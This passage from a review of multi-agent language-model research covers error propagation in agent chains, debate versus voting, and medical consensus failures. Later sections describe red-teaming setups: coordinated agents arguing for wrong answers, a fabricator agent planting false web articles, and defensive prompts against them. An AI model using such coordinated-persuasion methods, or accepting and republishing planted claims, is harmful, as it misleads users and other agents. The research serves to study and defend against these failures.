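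None of these categories covers a true claim that stays true, so the percentages must mainly describe claims that the scorer had already rated as doubtful. The 7.3% is a share of those claims and is a poor measure of the answer as a whole. Deleting a doubtful claim also improves the hallucination score but leaves the reader with less information, so part of the improvement may come from answers that assert less.

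Average hallucination scores differed more between topics, from 0.265 for photosynthesis to 0.487 for black holes, than between the first and last agents. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the difference between topics to abstract or broad subjects, but a less complete list of reference facts would have the same effect. Because the 500 chains cover only ten topics, they provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated questions would.

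### Whether the chain or the last model lowered the score

The main runs have a more serious problem, because their averages suggest that each model always held the same position in the chain. GPT-5.3's average hallucination score, 0.417564, is exactly the mean of the scores for first agents in the two-agent and three-agent chains, 0.412643 and 0.422485. LLaMA's average, 0.272413, is exactly the score for third agents. The published average over all 1,250 answers can also be reproduced to six decimal places by assuming that GPT-5.3 wrote every first answer, DeepSeek every second and LLaMA every third.

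Every step along the chain therefore appears to have involved a switch to another model. The falling score could mean that later agents corrected earlier ones, or that LLaMA scores lower than GPT-5.3 regardless of its input. LLaMA's score when answering alone would help settle this, but the paper does not report it. The single-agent score of 0.417 is almost identical to GPT-5.3's average, which suggests that GPT-5.3 was the single agent used for comparison.

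A separate experiment partly untangles the two explanations. Jamshidi and colleagues arranged the three models in all six possible orders, so each model came last twice:

| Last model in the chain | Final hallucination scores | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-70B | 0.263, 0.271 | 0.772, 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286, 0.304 | 0.776, 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326, 0.338 | 0.789, 0.791 |

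GPT-5.3's average score was 0.418 when it answered first and 0.332 when it answered last, after reading two other answers. When LLaMA answered last instead, the average was 0.267. On these figures, slightly more than half of the total fall came from revising earlier answers and the rest from the choice of the last model. This is a rough estimate, because the paper gives neither the number of runs for each order nor the first agents' scores in those runs. The order used in the main runs scored 0.272 in those runs and 0.263 in the comparison of orders, so differences of about 0.01 mean little.

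GPT-5.3's average accuracy was almost the same when it was the first agent (0.792) as when it was the last (0.790). The trade-off between fewer hallucinations and lower accuracy therefore seems to depend on which model finishes the answer, and may not be a general effect of longer chains.

Single-model methods achieved some of the same benefits. A model that revised its own answer had a hallucination score of 0.371, compared with 0.418 for a single attempt. An agent that retrieved documents before answering had a hallucination score of 0.352 and the highest factual accuracy, 0.815, although another comparison in the same paper lists 0.333 and 0.798 for this method. By either accuracy figure, it was more accurate than the chain.

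Planted errors would test propagation more directly. The experimental design includes them, as well as chains of five and seven agents, but the paper reports no scores for either. Groups do not always reduce errors. A six-agent network, described in the section on methods against hallucination, had an amplification factor of 1.34.

### Debating compared with voting

Debate allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can count the agents' votes before and after they read one another's answers. Choi and colleagues did this on seven benchmarks, which cover arithmetic, grade-school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, likely continuations of everyday scenes, common sense, and judgments about which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Each group had five agents running on the same small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama3.1-8B.

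A single Qwen agent averaged 72.1% accuracy across the benchmarks, a majority vote without debate 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. For Llama, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Longer debates usually gave worse results. After five rounds in which every agent read all the others' answers, the Qwen group fell to 70.5%, below a single agent. With both models, groups in which a central agent combined the others' answers also did worse than a single agent.

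The results differ by type of question, which the averages do not show. The following table shows the Qwen results for fully connected groups. The middle columns give the average accuracy of individual agents during the debate.

| Benchmark | One agent alone | Agents in round 1 | Agents in round 5 | Vote without debate | Vote after 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81% | 54% | 49% | 99% | 67% |
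| Grade-school mathematics | 87% | 77% | 73% | 94% | 83% |
| Medicine | 79% | 80% | 80% | 79% | 81% |
| Formal logic | 49% | 49% | 40% | 54% | 48% |
| Everyday scenes | 79% | 79% | 79% | 80% | 80% |
| Common sense | 82% | 82% | 83% | 83% | 84% |
| Preferred replies | 48% | 46% | 46% | 49% | 51% |

With Qwen, voting leads overall only because of the two mathematical benchmarks. On the other five, a two-round debate averaged 70.3% and a vote without debate 69.1%. With Llama, voting still led on these five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. Outside mathematics, voting and a short debate were thus about equally accurate, though debate requires more computation.

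Individual accuracy stayed nearly constant between the first and fifth rounds on most benchmarks, which fits the martingale theorem. Choi and colleagues number the initial answers as round 0, so the round 1 answers probably came after the agents had read one another's answers once. A much larger change seems to have happened by then. Accuracy on arithmetic had fallen from 81% to 54%, which would not happen in a debate that is neutral on average.

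Some of these changes may reflect how the software extracts answers. Choi and colleagues told agents to state their final answer in a fixed format, and voting beat a two-round debate on grade-school mathematics by 94.0% to 88.7%. When they extracted answers with the earlier method of Du and colleagues, debate won by 75.3% to 67.0%. The earlier method marked many correct answers as wrong because it could not find them in the text, and debate may have helped partly by making answers easier to find. This casts some doubt on the gains that Du and colleagues reported, although they used a different model.

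The main result held for stronger models. With Qwen2.5-32B, voting and the best debate scored within half a percentage point of each other on both benchmarks tested. Groups of three GPT-4 agents also showed no consistent benefit from debate. Giving agents different professions had mixed results. A group that included a doctor and a psychologist scored 84.2% on medicine by debating and 82.4% by voting. But on grade-school mathematics, a group of mixed professions scored 80.3% in a fully connected debate and 93.7% by voting.

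Choi and colleagues also tried to stop agents from abandoning good answers. When agents kept any answer that matched the previous majority, accuracy after five rounds rose from about 71% to 75%. When they instead adopted the majority answer 30% of the time, accuracy rose to 76%, slightly below that of a vote without debate. In an idealised version, the software froze an agent's answer as soon as it was correct, and the group reached 83%. This figure overstates what better arguments could achieve, because an agent that guesses in every round gets several chances and keeps its first correct guess.

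### Teams that carry out longer tasks

Voting works well when every agent can attempt the whole question. Many practical tasks instead require agents to search, use tools and act on what they find. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with teams on six benchmarks of this kind. Its 260 configurations combine these benchmarks with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and five designs: a single agent, independent agents, agents with a coordinator, agents that debate, and a hybrid of the last two. Every design had the same total computing budget, so each member of a team could do less work than a single agent.

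The changes in the last two columns are relative to the single agent. For instance, a gain of 80.8% in financial analysis means that success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% of tasks.

| Task | Success of one agent | Independent agents | Agents with a coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
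| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Over all benchmarks and team designs, the average change was −0.3%. Judging from the logs, results probably differed so much between tasks because some tasks are easier to divide among agents. For a financial question, one agent can read company filings while another follows the news and a third examines the effect on operations. A single agent needs only three steps to craft a wall in Minecraft: finding the recipe, placing the materials and making the object. A team split these steps among different agents and used much of its budget on messages about them.

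The software in this study joined the independent agents' outputs together without comparing them or taking a majority vote, so the agents' poor results do not contradict the success of voting in the experiments by Choi and colleagues.

Kim and colleagues also report that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. They call this ceiling their most robust finding, but their statistics support it less firmly. It corresponds to a term in their model that combines single-agent success with the number of agents. That term is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for all the data coming from six benchmarks. The term that remains significant shows only that systems tend to do better on tasks that a single agent also does well. The threshold did fit 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line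 work. In office tasks, however, debating agents improved by 5.6% on a single-agent success rate of 62.9%.

Small samples are another limitation. For software repair and command-line work, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, so each result is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. Chance does not easily explain the losses in Minecraft and the gains in finance, which are large and consistent across designs, but it could easily explain most of the smaller differences in the table.

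### What the factors 17.2 and 4.4 measure

People often quote this study for its finding that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times and agents with a coordinator 4.4 times. Banu compares these benchmark figures with theory. The figures do not mean that the teams gave 17.2 or 4.4 times as many wrong answers.

Kim and colleagues define two measures of amplification. The task-level factor divides the share of tasks that a team fails by the share that a single agent fails. They put this factor at about 1.1 to 1.3. The published success rates for all benchmarks together give slightly lower values:

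- Independent agents failed on 63.0% of tasks and single agents on 53.4%, a factor of 1.18.
- Agents with a coordinator failed on 53.7%, a factor of 1.01.
- Debating agents failed on 52.3%, a factor of 0.98.

No team could have reached 17.2 on this measure, because even a team that failed every task would have a factor of only 1/0.534, or 1.87.

The larger numbers come from the trace-level factor. Kim and colleagues analyse the text of execution traces, which are logs of what the agents wrote and did, to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. The factor is 7.8 for debating agents and 5.1 for hybrid teams. The researchers use the same value for each design across all six benchmarks. Because the factor measures extra work, it can exceed the limit of 3 that Banu's formula sets for the chance of failure in a team of three.

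The trace-level factor also had no significant effect on success once the statistical model included efficiency and the other coordination measures. A coordinator did catch some mistakes. Teams with a coordinator overlooked information established earlier in 8.3% of cases, compared with 15.8% to 25.2% for agents working alone. Yet these teams completed 46.3% of tasks overall, almost the same as the 46.6% for single agents. They needed nearly four times as many turns, so the extra coordination may have cancelled out the benefit of checking.

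### Medical teams and the quality of their agreement

Final accuracy can also hide how a group reached its answer. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined six systems whose agents imitate a consultation between doctors. In some, specialist agents discuss a case until they agree, while in others the agents vote or a supervisor combines their opinions. The researchers used 3,600 logs to develop a list of ten recurrent failures, which clinicians reviewed. They then tested all six systems on 100 questions from each of six medical datasets, using four models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases.

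Adding up the published results gives an accuracy of 73.7% for single models and between 70.2% and 74.3% for the six systems. The best system answered only 15 more questions correctly than the single models, out of 2,395 with valid answers.

Individual combinations varied more. On a set of difficult exam questions, one system raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy from 33% to 41%. On questions about research abstracts, GPT-5.2 alone was right 77% of the time, compared with 67% to 72% in the six systems. With 100 questions per combination, differences of a few points may be chance. The study compared the systems only with one answer from a single model, so a majority vote might have produced the same gains with less computation.

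An auditing agent looked for the ten failures while the systems worked. Its results show the percentage of applicable cases in which each failure occurred at least once:

| Failure | Cases |
|---|---|
| Agents repeated their first views without adding evidence | 98.4% |
| A "specialist" gave only general medical reasoning | 42.7% |
| The final decision relied on an agent's role or style | 28.8% |
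| The assigned specialists did not fit the question | 22.7% |
| The system changed its view between rounds without new evidence | 18.5% |
| An agent misread or invented a fact in the case | 16.6% |
| Agents left a factual conflict unresolved | 9.3% |
| The final decision ignored contradictory reasoning | 5.5% |
| A wrong majority overruled a correct minority | 5.1% |
| An agent ignored an image or avoided the question about it | 4.6% |

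An error can spread even when the first answer is right. In one case, an agent looking at a pathology image chose the correct option but mistook the specimen label for a surgical clamp and described the scene as an operation. The other agents accepted and developed this description, and they eventually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer. In another case, two specialists kept to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the agent that combined the opinions followed a third agent because that agent's role was "Radiology".

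The most common failure, agents repeating views, is probably the least informative. Roughly three quarters of answers were correct, so most cases with repeated views must have ended in a correct answer, and agents have little to add when an easy question already has the right answer. Overruling a correct minority is rarer but does direct harm, because the group rejects a correct answer it already had.

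Some failures became much more frequent in later rounds. For instance, reliance on an agent's role rose from 35.3% of audited decisions in the first synthesis to 68.8% in the third. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a bias that grows stronger with discussion. However, several of the systems stop as soon as the agents agree, so only disputed cases reach their third round. The rise could therefore come from harder cases rather than a change in the agents' behaviour.

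The auditor was a language model, Gemini-3-Flash, which also powered some of the systems under test. Clinicians reviewed 400 of its judgments. They agreed with 152 of the 200 failures it reported and with 194 of the 200 cases in which it found none. The table's rates for common failures are therefore probably somewhat too high. Agreement was weaker for invented facts, the category closest to hallucination, than for most other failures.

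### What benchmark questions leave out

To compare the medical systems, Zhu and colleagues removed all open-ended questions from the image datasets and converted the remaining material to multiple choice. This makes scoring reliable, but a correct option can accompany a false explanation. In one case, three specialists chose the same answer using incompatible rules for judging how far a cancer had spread. Only the chosen option affects a benchmark score, but a patient or doctor using an open-ended system would also read the explanation and might base the next decision on it.

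Benchmarks also supply the relevant information in advance and guarantee that an answer exists. In a clinic, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order, the results may change over several days, and patients have preferences about treatment. A group that chooses well among five options may still fail to notice that essential information is missing, and none of these medical questions tests whether the group would ask for it.

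Voting also becomes harder, because two good free-text answers rarely use the same words. Choi and colleagues could not take an ordinary vote when they tried debate on news summaries, so they reported the best agent in each round, judged by how many words its summary shared with a reference. This score rose from 0.276 for the best single agent to 0.283 after three rounds, while a related score based on word order fell slightly. Neither score measures truth, since a summary can share most of its words with the reference and still reverse an important fact. Choosing the best agent also requires a reference summary, which users do not have.

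The experiments by Jamshidi and colleagues come closest to open-ended use, because their agents wrote free text. The results depend on whether the list of reference facts is complete and whether the LLM judge detects plausible falsehoods. The researchers tuned the scoring method on annotated examples, but they do not report how often its scores match human readers' judgements of the answers in the chains.

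## Experiments on herding, repetition and shared false memories

When an agent changes its answer during a debate, it may have read a better argument or it may only be following the others, and accuracy scores cannot distinguish the two. The experiments in this section control what agents learn about one another, from bare popularity counts to articles that argue for a falsehood, and compare their choices with those of agents given no such information. Most models shifted their choices substantially towards the group's, but the size of the shift depended on the model and the kind of information it received.

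### An artificial music market

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) adapts Music Lab, an experiment that Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006. In the original, people listened to songs by unknown bands and could download the ones they liked. Only some of them could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song.

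In the new version, agents chose among 48 songs that a music generator had produced for the experiment, so the models were unlikely to have met them in training. Each agent had a persona with an age, a gender, a country and two favourite kinds of music. Its turn had two steps:

1. The agent saw all 48 titles and picked exactly four.
2. It read the lyrics of those four songs and recommended as many of them as it wished, from none to all.

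Each recommendation added one to the song's count before the next agent's turn.

The researchers ran 17 separate populations, or "worlds", for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in total. One world had 1,440 agents, who saw no counts. The other 16 had 720 agents each. In eight worlds with weak influence, agents saw the counts beside song titles listed in random order. In eight with strong influence, they saw the counts and the most recommended songs appeared at the top of the list. Every world started with counts of zero, and the agents never exchanged messages.

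A song that no agent picks in the first step cannot gain recommendations, however good its lyrics are. Narrow attention has a similar effect in the mathematical models, except that here the agents choose what to read.

### Measuring divergence and unpredictability

Hashemi and colleagues calculate each song's market share, which is its fraction of all recommendations in a world. The shares in the world without counts show what a model's agents prefer when they choose independently. The divergence of an influenced world from these preferences is

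D = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

where p_i is the market share of song i in the influenced world and q_i is its share in the independent one. The researchers add half a recommendation to every song's count, so that the formula never divides by zero. D is zero when the two sets of shares are identical.

Unpredictability measures how much songs' market shares differ between the influenced worlds. For each song, the researchers average the difference in market share over all 28 pairs of worlds, and then average the results over all songs.

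Suppose there are only two songs, A and B, and independent agents recommend them equally often. If A gets 90% of recommendations in every influenced world, the divergence is about 0.37 and the unpredictability is zero. If A gets 90% in some worlds and B gets 90% in others, the divergence is still 0.37, but the unpredictability is above zero because the worlds differ. Since the worlds started out identical, such differences show that chance early choices decided which song won.

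### How early leads grew

All 13 models diverged significantly from their independent choices once agents could see the counts. Average divergence was about nine times the human value under weak influence and four times under strong influence. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, diverged less. Non-reasoning models diverged 2.4 times as far under weak influence and 3.2 times as far under strong influence. Under strong influence, GPT-5 came close to the human value, while the small open model Gemma 3 4B diverged more than eight times as far.

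Unpredictability averaged 0.0239 under strong influence, compared with 0.0028 between groups that saw no counts. These numbers look small because they are averages over 48 songs. To reproduce one influenced world's shares in another, one would have to reassign about 57% of the recommendations, compared with only about 7% between independent groups. Non-reasoning models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. Reasoning models were slightly more unpredictable than people on average, but three were slightly less unpredictable than people under strong influence.

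The first 30 agents in a world had a large effect on the other 690. With Gemma 3 4B under strong influence, a song's market share among the first 30 agents had a correlation of 0.998 with its share among all later ones, while its popularity had a correlation of only 0.12 with its share in the independent world. For GPT-5, the correlations were 0.89 and 0.82, so popular songs were mostly ones its agents would have liked anyway.

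A weak song can lose an early lead if later participants judge it on its merits. To test for this self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each world's recommendations with the independent ranking. Among people, the later half was closer to the independent ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. The average correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 under weak influence and from 0.58 to 0.66 under strong influence. Among the models, the changes went in both directions and averaged almost zero under strong influence. The models might still correct themselves in longer runs, since each world stopped after 720 agents.

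When agents could read the lyrics of 12 songs instead of four, average divergence fell from 1.19 to 0.75, so some of the herding seems to come from agents examining so few songs. Making the models' output less random did not reduce the herding.

### Why the comparison with people is only qualitative

The people in Music Lab heard recordings, tried as many songs as they liked and downloaded songs for themselves. The agents always read the lyrics of four songs and recommended songs to others, which gave them a better reason to consider popularity than people choosing for themselves. In the human experiment with weak influence, the songs appeared in a grid instead of a list. Hashemi and colleagues therefore treat the human data as a qualitative benchmark and call for an experiment that gives people the same task as the agents.

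Two other differences affect the size of the gap, probably in opposite directions. People tended to choose songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, and most of the models did not. People were therefore responding partly to position when they saw ranked lists, so the true gap in susceptibility to popularity may be larger than the reported one.

But before seeing any counts, the models also concentrated on fewer songs than people did. Their Gini coefficient, which is zero when all songs are equally popular, averaged 0.45, compared with 0.19 for people. This concentration may inflate the models' divergence values, because divergence rises steeply when a song that independent agents almost ignored becomes popular. The gap between models and people is much smaller on unpredictability, which does not use the independent ranking.

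### Repeating a claim without arguing for it

Herding in the music market moves a population away from its own taste, but it isn't an error, because songs have no right answer. Simulations of misinformation need agents that respond to factual claims as people do. People rate a claim as more true if they have encountered it before, a well-established response called the illusory truth effect. Familiarity can also make people rate something as more likeable or important, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. A rise in truth ratings is therefore evidence of changed belief only if it exceeds the rise in these other ratings.

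*Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák, 2026) separated the two effects in a simulated social media feed. A single agent read five feeds of four posts each and could comment on, reshare or ignore each post. One statement appeared in all five feeds, and 15 others appeared once. The agent then rated the repeated statement and three new ones from 1 to 7 for one quality (truth, importance, interest or sentiment). Four models gave a total of 336,000 ratings, covering 100 statements and many different feeds. The table shows how much higher the average rating was for repeated statements than for new ones.

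| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Bouleimen and colleagues conclude that Gemma shows an illusory truth effect, because its truth ratings rose most, and that Qwen shows mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose even more than its truth ratings. Llama's truth ratings rose slightly, but all its other ratings fell. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change significantly, and it rated repeated statements as less interesting.

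The conclusion about Gemma is less certain than the table suggests. In a separate analysis of statements that Gemma had rated 4 when new, repetition raised truth ratings by 0.87 and importance ratings by 0.88. As initial ratings rose, the gain in importance shrank faster than the gain in truth, which lowered the average gain in importance. Whether Gemma appears to respond differently to truth therefore depends partly on which statements researchers choose.

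The repeated posts were also still in the model's input when it gave its ratings, so the experiment does not test memory over time. In the 1977 study that discovered the effect, people rated statements in sessions two weeks apart.

In a simulation of how a rumour spreads, the choice of model could determine whether repetition has any effect. The surrounding posts accounted for about 25% of the variation in ratings, while repetition, the model and the type of rating together accounted for 6%. Resistance to repetition does not seem to protect a model from other social signals. Under strong influence in the music market, all the reasoning models except GPT-5 nano diverged less than every non-reasoning model.

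### False memories from misleading peers

In many multi-agent systems, agents also read arguments for a claim. The Mandela effect is named after a false memory, shared by many people, that Nelson Mandela died in prison in the 1980s. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) introduces ManBench, a benchmark that tests whether a group can give an agent such a false memory. Its 4,838 multiple-choice questions have known answers and cover subjects from historical anachronisms to sports.

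One question asks how many tails humans have. The agent under test first answers alone. A language model then selects the most tempting wrong answer, in this case "three", and other agents argue for it on instruction, for example by citing tail-like structures in human embryos. The benchmark varies both the group and the time at which the agent answers:

- In a generic group, all the misleading agents have the same instructions.
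- In a role-based group, one agent proposes the wrong answer, another adds invented details, a third agrees, a fourth endorses it as an expert, and a fifth expresses doubt before giving in.
- In the short-term condition, the agent answers as soon as it has read the conversation.
- In the long-term condition, the agent first writes a summary of its conclusions. It then answers the question again with only this summary as background.

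These combinations, together with the initial question, make five protocols. The main measure, the reality shift rate, is the share of questions that an agent answered correctly alone but incorrectly after the discussion. The table shows this rate for five of the 13 models.

| Model | Wrong when alone | Shift, generic group, short-term | Shift, generic group, long-term | Shift, role-based group, short-term |
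|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6% | 27.4% | 3.0% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.5% | 15.5% | 11.3% | 35.2% |
| GPT-4o | 26.0% | 46.0% | 36.5% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.5% | 67.0% | 47.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 44.6% | 61.7% | 85.1% | 99.5% |

Knowing a subject well did little to protect the models from group influence. On general knowledge, they were wrong only 9.4% of the time when alone, but a generic group led them to abandon 48.1% of their correct answers.

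The table leaves out role-based groups in the long-term condition because the published figures are inconsistent. With a shift rate of 1.7%, GPT-5's total error rate could be at most 19%, but the reported rate is 39.3%. The same inconsistency affects ten of the 13 models.

Most models shifted less in the long-term condition. Xu and colleagues attribute this to memory decay, but the summary stays intact, so nothing in the procedure would make a memory decay. A likelier explanation is that writing the summary gives the agent an opportunity to reason, while the short-term condition requires only an answer. In the published example about tails, the agent's summary already rejects the misleading claims. In generic groups, however, Llama3.1-8B shifted more in the long-term condition, so summaries can also entrench an error.

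The effect also depended on the number of misleading agents. In generic groups, it grew until there were about seven of them and then levelled off. In role-based groups, it peaked at six, and with nine or more, the agent made fewer mistakes than it did alone. Xu and colleagues suspect that a large, coordinated group looks like a conspiracy. Most of the agents added after the eighth only expressed agreement, which may have made the coordination easier to notice.

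These tests put an agent under unusual pressure because every peer deliberately argues for the same wrong answer. A milder version can arise by accident in groups of honest agents, since language models often make the same mistakes. ManBench tests only one agent at a time, so it cannot show whether a misled agent would go on to mislead others.

### Defences that preserve useful advice

Xu and colleagues tested two defensive prompts. "Cognitive anchoring" tells the agent to form its own answer first, treat the others' statements as unverified and change its mind only for a clearly better argument. "Source scrutiny" tells it to look for signs of coordinated persuasion. When GPT-4o faced a generic group in the short-term condition, anchoring reduced its shift rate from 46.0% to 17.8% and source scrutiny reduced it to 26.5%. Both prompts also make the agent write an analysis before its final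 answer, which it could not do without them, so part of the improvement may come from the extra reasoning.

The researchers also trained Llama3.1-8B on 1,000 examples of successful resistance. Its shift rate in role-based groups fell from 99.5% to 18.2%, but it had learned to reject whatever the group said. When its peers argued for the right answer, it changed 38.5% of its previously correct answers to wrong ones. Adding 1,000 training examples with helpful peers reduced this figure to 1.1%. The shift rate with misleading peers rose slightly, to 21.5%, so the first version would have seemed the better defence in a test with only misleading peers.

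### False claims on a shared web

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, studied what happens when misled agents can pass a claim on. Their simulation resembles public agent communities such as Moltbook. Five honest agents and one "fabricator" exchange messages, keep private memories and search a small simulated web, which at first contains only genuine background pages. The fabricator publishes an article and sends messages in support of an invented claim, for instance that Xiaomi released a wristband called the Smart Band Rowan in 2022. Ten rounds follow, each with four steps:

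1. Each agent searches the web for the claim and receives three results.
2. It reads its neighbours' latest messages, decides whether to accept or reject the claim or remain uncertain, and writes a short message of its own.
3. It rewrites its private memory.
4. If it accepts the claim, it publishes an article that others can find in the next round.

The study tested ten models on 540 false claims, which ranged from highly plausible to impossible. When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0% and 9.1% of them. After ten rounds, the share of honest agents that accepted a claim averaged 35.1% for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4% for GPT-5.5 and 94.5% for Qwen3-32B. Plausible claims spread more easily, but agents running on the Qwen models still accepted 82.4% of the impossible ones, which contradict a definition, an official rule or a law of physics.

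A trial with GPT-5.5 shows how a fabricated claim can gain apparent support. In the first round, one honest agent found the fabricator's article about the Rowan wristband and two pages about other Xiaomi products. It answered "uncertain" because no independent source confirmed the article. By the second round, other agents had accepted the claim and published articles. The honest agent received a message from a neighbour who believed the claim, and its search returned three articles about the Rowan, one by the fabricator and two by misled agents. It accepted the claim and published another article, although the message and all three articles stemmed from the same invention.

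The claim can spread without such republishing, though. With Qwen3-8B, 83.1% of honest agents accepted it when only the fabricator could publish, compared with 84.4% in the normal setting. Search results alone produced 85.0% acceptance, while conversation alone produced 27.5%. The high figures therefore mostly measure how readily agents believe what they find in a search. Topology barely affected the final result for most models because every agent could search the same web.

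No model could have known from its training whether a minor product like the Rowan wristband existed, so believing in it was not a serious error of judgment. Accepting the impossible claims is better evidence of credulity. But all 540 claims were false, so the study does not show how often the same agents would accept a true claim that was new to them.

False beliefs also affected later decisions. For 260 of the claims, the researchers asked each agent to recommend three items from the relevant category, such as wristbands. Between 13.1% and 75.8% of answers included the nonexistent item, depending on the model and whether it could search again.

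### After the fabricator leaves

In another set of trials, the fabricator stopped taking part before its turn in round 5. Over the next five rounds, the share of believers changed by no more than 0.8 percentage points at any level of plausibility, with either Qwen3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. A fabricator that stayed active until the end gained at most 2.6 points more. The false articles remained on the web, and search results alone are enough to convince most Qwen3-8B agents, so the articles may be the only reason the belief persisted. Testing whether private memories also sustain it would require trials that delete the articles.

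Yu and colleagues then compared four interventions, using Qwen3-8B agents. Without any of them, 84.4% of honest agents believed the claim at the end.

| Intervention | Start | Final acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder to judge independently and assess sources | Before the claim spreads | 79.7% |
| "Official source" label on the genuine pages | Before the claim spreads | 83.4% |
| One article refuting the claim | After round 5 | 57.1% |
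| Fact-check notice to every honest agent | After round 5 | 27.8% |

The late interventions, the refutation and the notice, worked better, but they also differ from the early ones in content because they address the specific claim. The reminder is general, and the official label marks pages that never mention the invented item and so cannot contradict it. A specific warning before the first round might work better than any of these four, but the study did not test one.

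The fact-check notice also depends on agents trusting the platform, because it states that a review found the claim false but gives no evidence. Agents that accept such a notice might also reject a true claim if the platform wrongly labelled it false. These experiments included no true claims, so they could not test this.

### Whether more capable models herd less

Hashemi and colleagues found less herding in models with higher scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, science and other tasks. The rank correlation between this score and divergence was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence, though the weaker correlation was just short of statistical significance.

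In the position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026) reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that larger models settle on a consensus too early because they write more persuasive explanations and defer more to those of others. In their experiment, chains of four agents, playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate, assessed 5,760 invented loan applications. Each agent read the application and all earlier opinions. With a model of 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), the agents agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. With models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, they agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors.

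High agreement alone does not prove that agents follow one another, because capable agents may reach the same decision independently. The music experiment included a world without counts to separate these explanations. Bajaj and colleagues also ran groups in which the four agents judged each application on their own, but they do not report how often those agents agreed.

Their data on the order of the agents are more informative. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2% depending on the order of the four agents. More than a fifth of applications must therefore have received different decisions under the two most extreme orders, even though the agents within each chain almost always agreed. This is good evidence that large models follow earlier opinions. With the small model, the approval rate ranged from 36.4% to 95.4%. The range was therefore 59 percentage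 points with the small model and 21.7 with the large one, although the paper states that sensitivity to order does not shrink with scale.

The studies also compare different kinds of capability and expose agents to different kinds of influence:

| Study | What agents read | Models compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashemi and colleagues | Popularity counts | 13 models with different benchmark scores | Models with higher scores stay closer to their independent choices |
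| Bajaj and colleagues | Earlier agents' opinions and reasons | One small model and two large ones | Large models agree more but depend less on order |
| Xu and colleagues | Misleading arguments | Several sizes within model families | Larger Claude and GPT models resist better, while larger Qwen3 models do slightly worse |
| Yu and colleagues | Articles and messages | Ten models from five families | Claude models and GPT-5.5 accept the fewest false claims, while acceptance rises from Qwen3-8B to Qwen3-32B |

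Model size alone is a poor predictor of susceptibility to social influence. Even in the music market, the three sizes of Gemma 3 show no steady trend. The correlation between popularity and independent appeal under strong influence was 0.12 for the smallest model, 0.43 for the middle one and 0.18 for the largest. The five reasoning models account for much of the overall relationship with capability, and Bajaj and colleagues tested no reasoning models. The earlier research that Hashemi and colleagues review is also mixed. Larger models agreed more with their users in one study but resisted wrong peers better in another.

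Another reason for the conflicting results is that a more capable model may be both harder to persuade and better at persuading. The main experiment by Yu and colleagues could not separate these abilities because the fabricator and the honest agents ran on the same model. In further trials on 100 claims, they always used Qwen3-8B as the fabricator. With this weaker fabricator, acceptance of the false claims fell from 47.2% to 10.0% among Claude Opus 5 agents and from 52.3% to 30.6% among GPT-5.5 agents. Among Llama-3.1-8B agents, it rose from 64.7% to 81.2%. A group's resistance to a false claim therefore depends on which model argues for it, and a capable model that resists weaker agents may still be persuaded by a copy of itself.

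## Experiments that change the values of some agents

Researchers can plant values among agents much as they plant false claims. They push some agents towards or away from a value and observe the rest. Two 2026 experiments do this at different scales. ValueFlow measures how far an agent's answers shift when its peers express different values, and how far the change spreads through a network. CIVA instructs agents to hold particular values and counts how many survive in a community that competes for resources.

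### Measuring one agent's response

Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, start from the 56 items of the Schwartz Value Survey, an earlier questionnaire whose items fall under the ten basic values. For each item, the measurement has four steps:

1. A language model writes ten yes-or-no questions. "Yes" supports the value in seven of them and rejects it in three. One question about equality is "Should everyone have the same opportunities in society?"
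2. Five agents answer the questions. Some of them have instructions to endorse or reject the value strongly.
3. The agent under test reads these five answers and writes its own, in at most 50 words.
4. An LLM judge rates each answer from 0 (a clear no) to 10 (a clear yes). The software reverses the ratings for the three negative questions and averages all ten.

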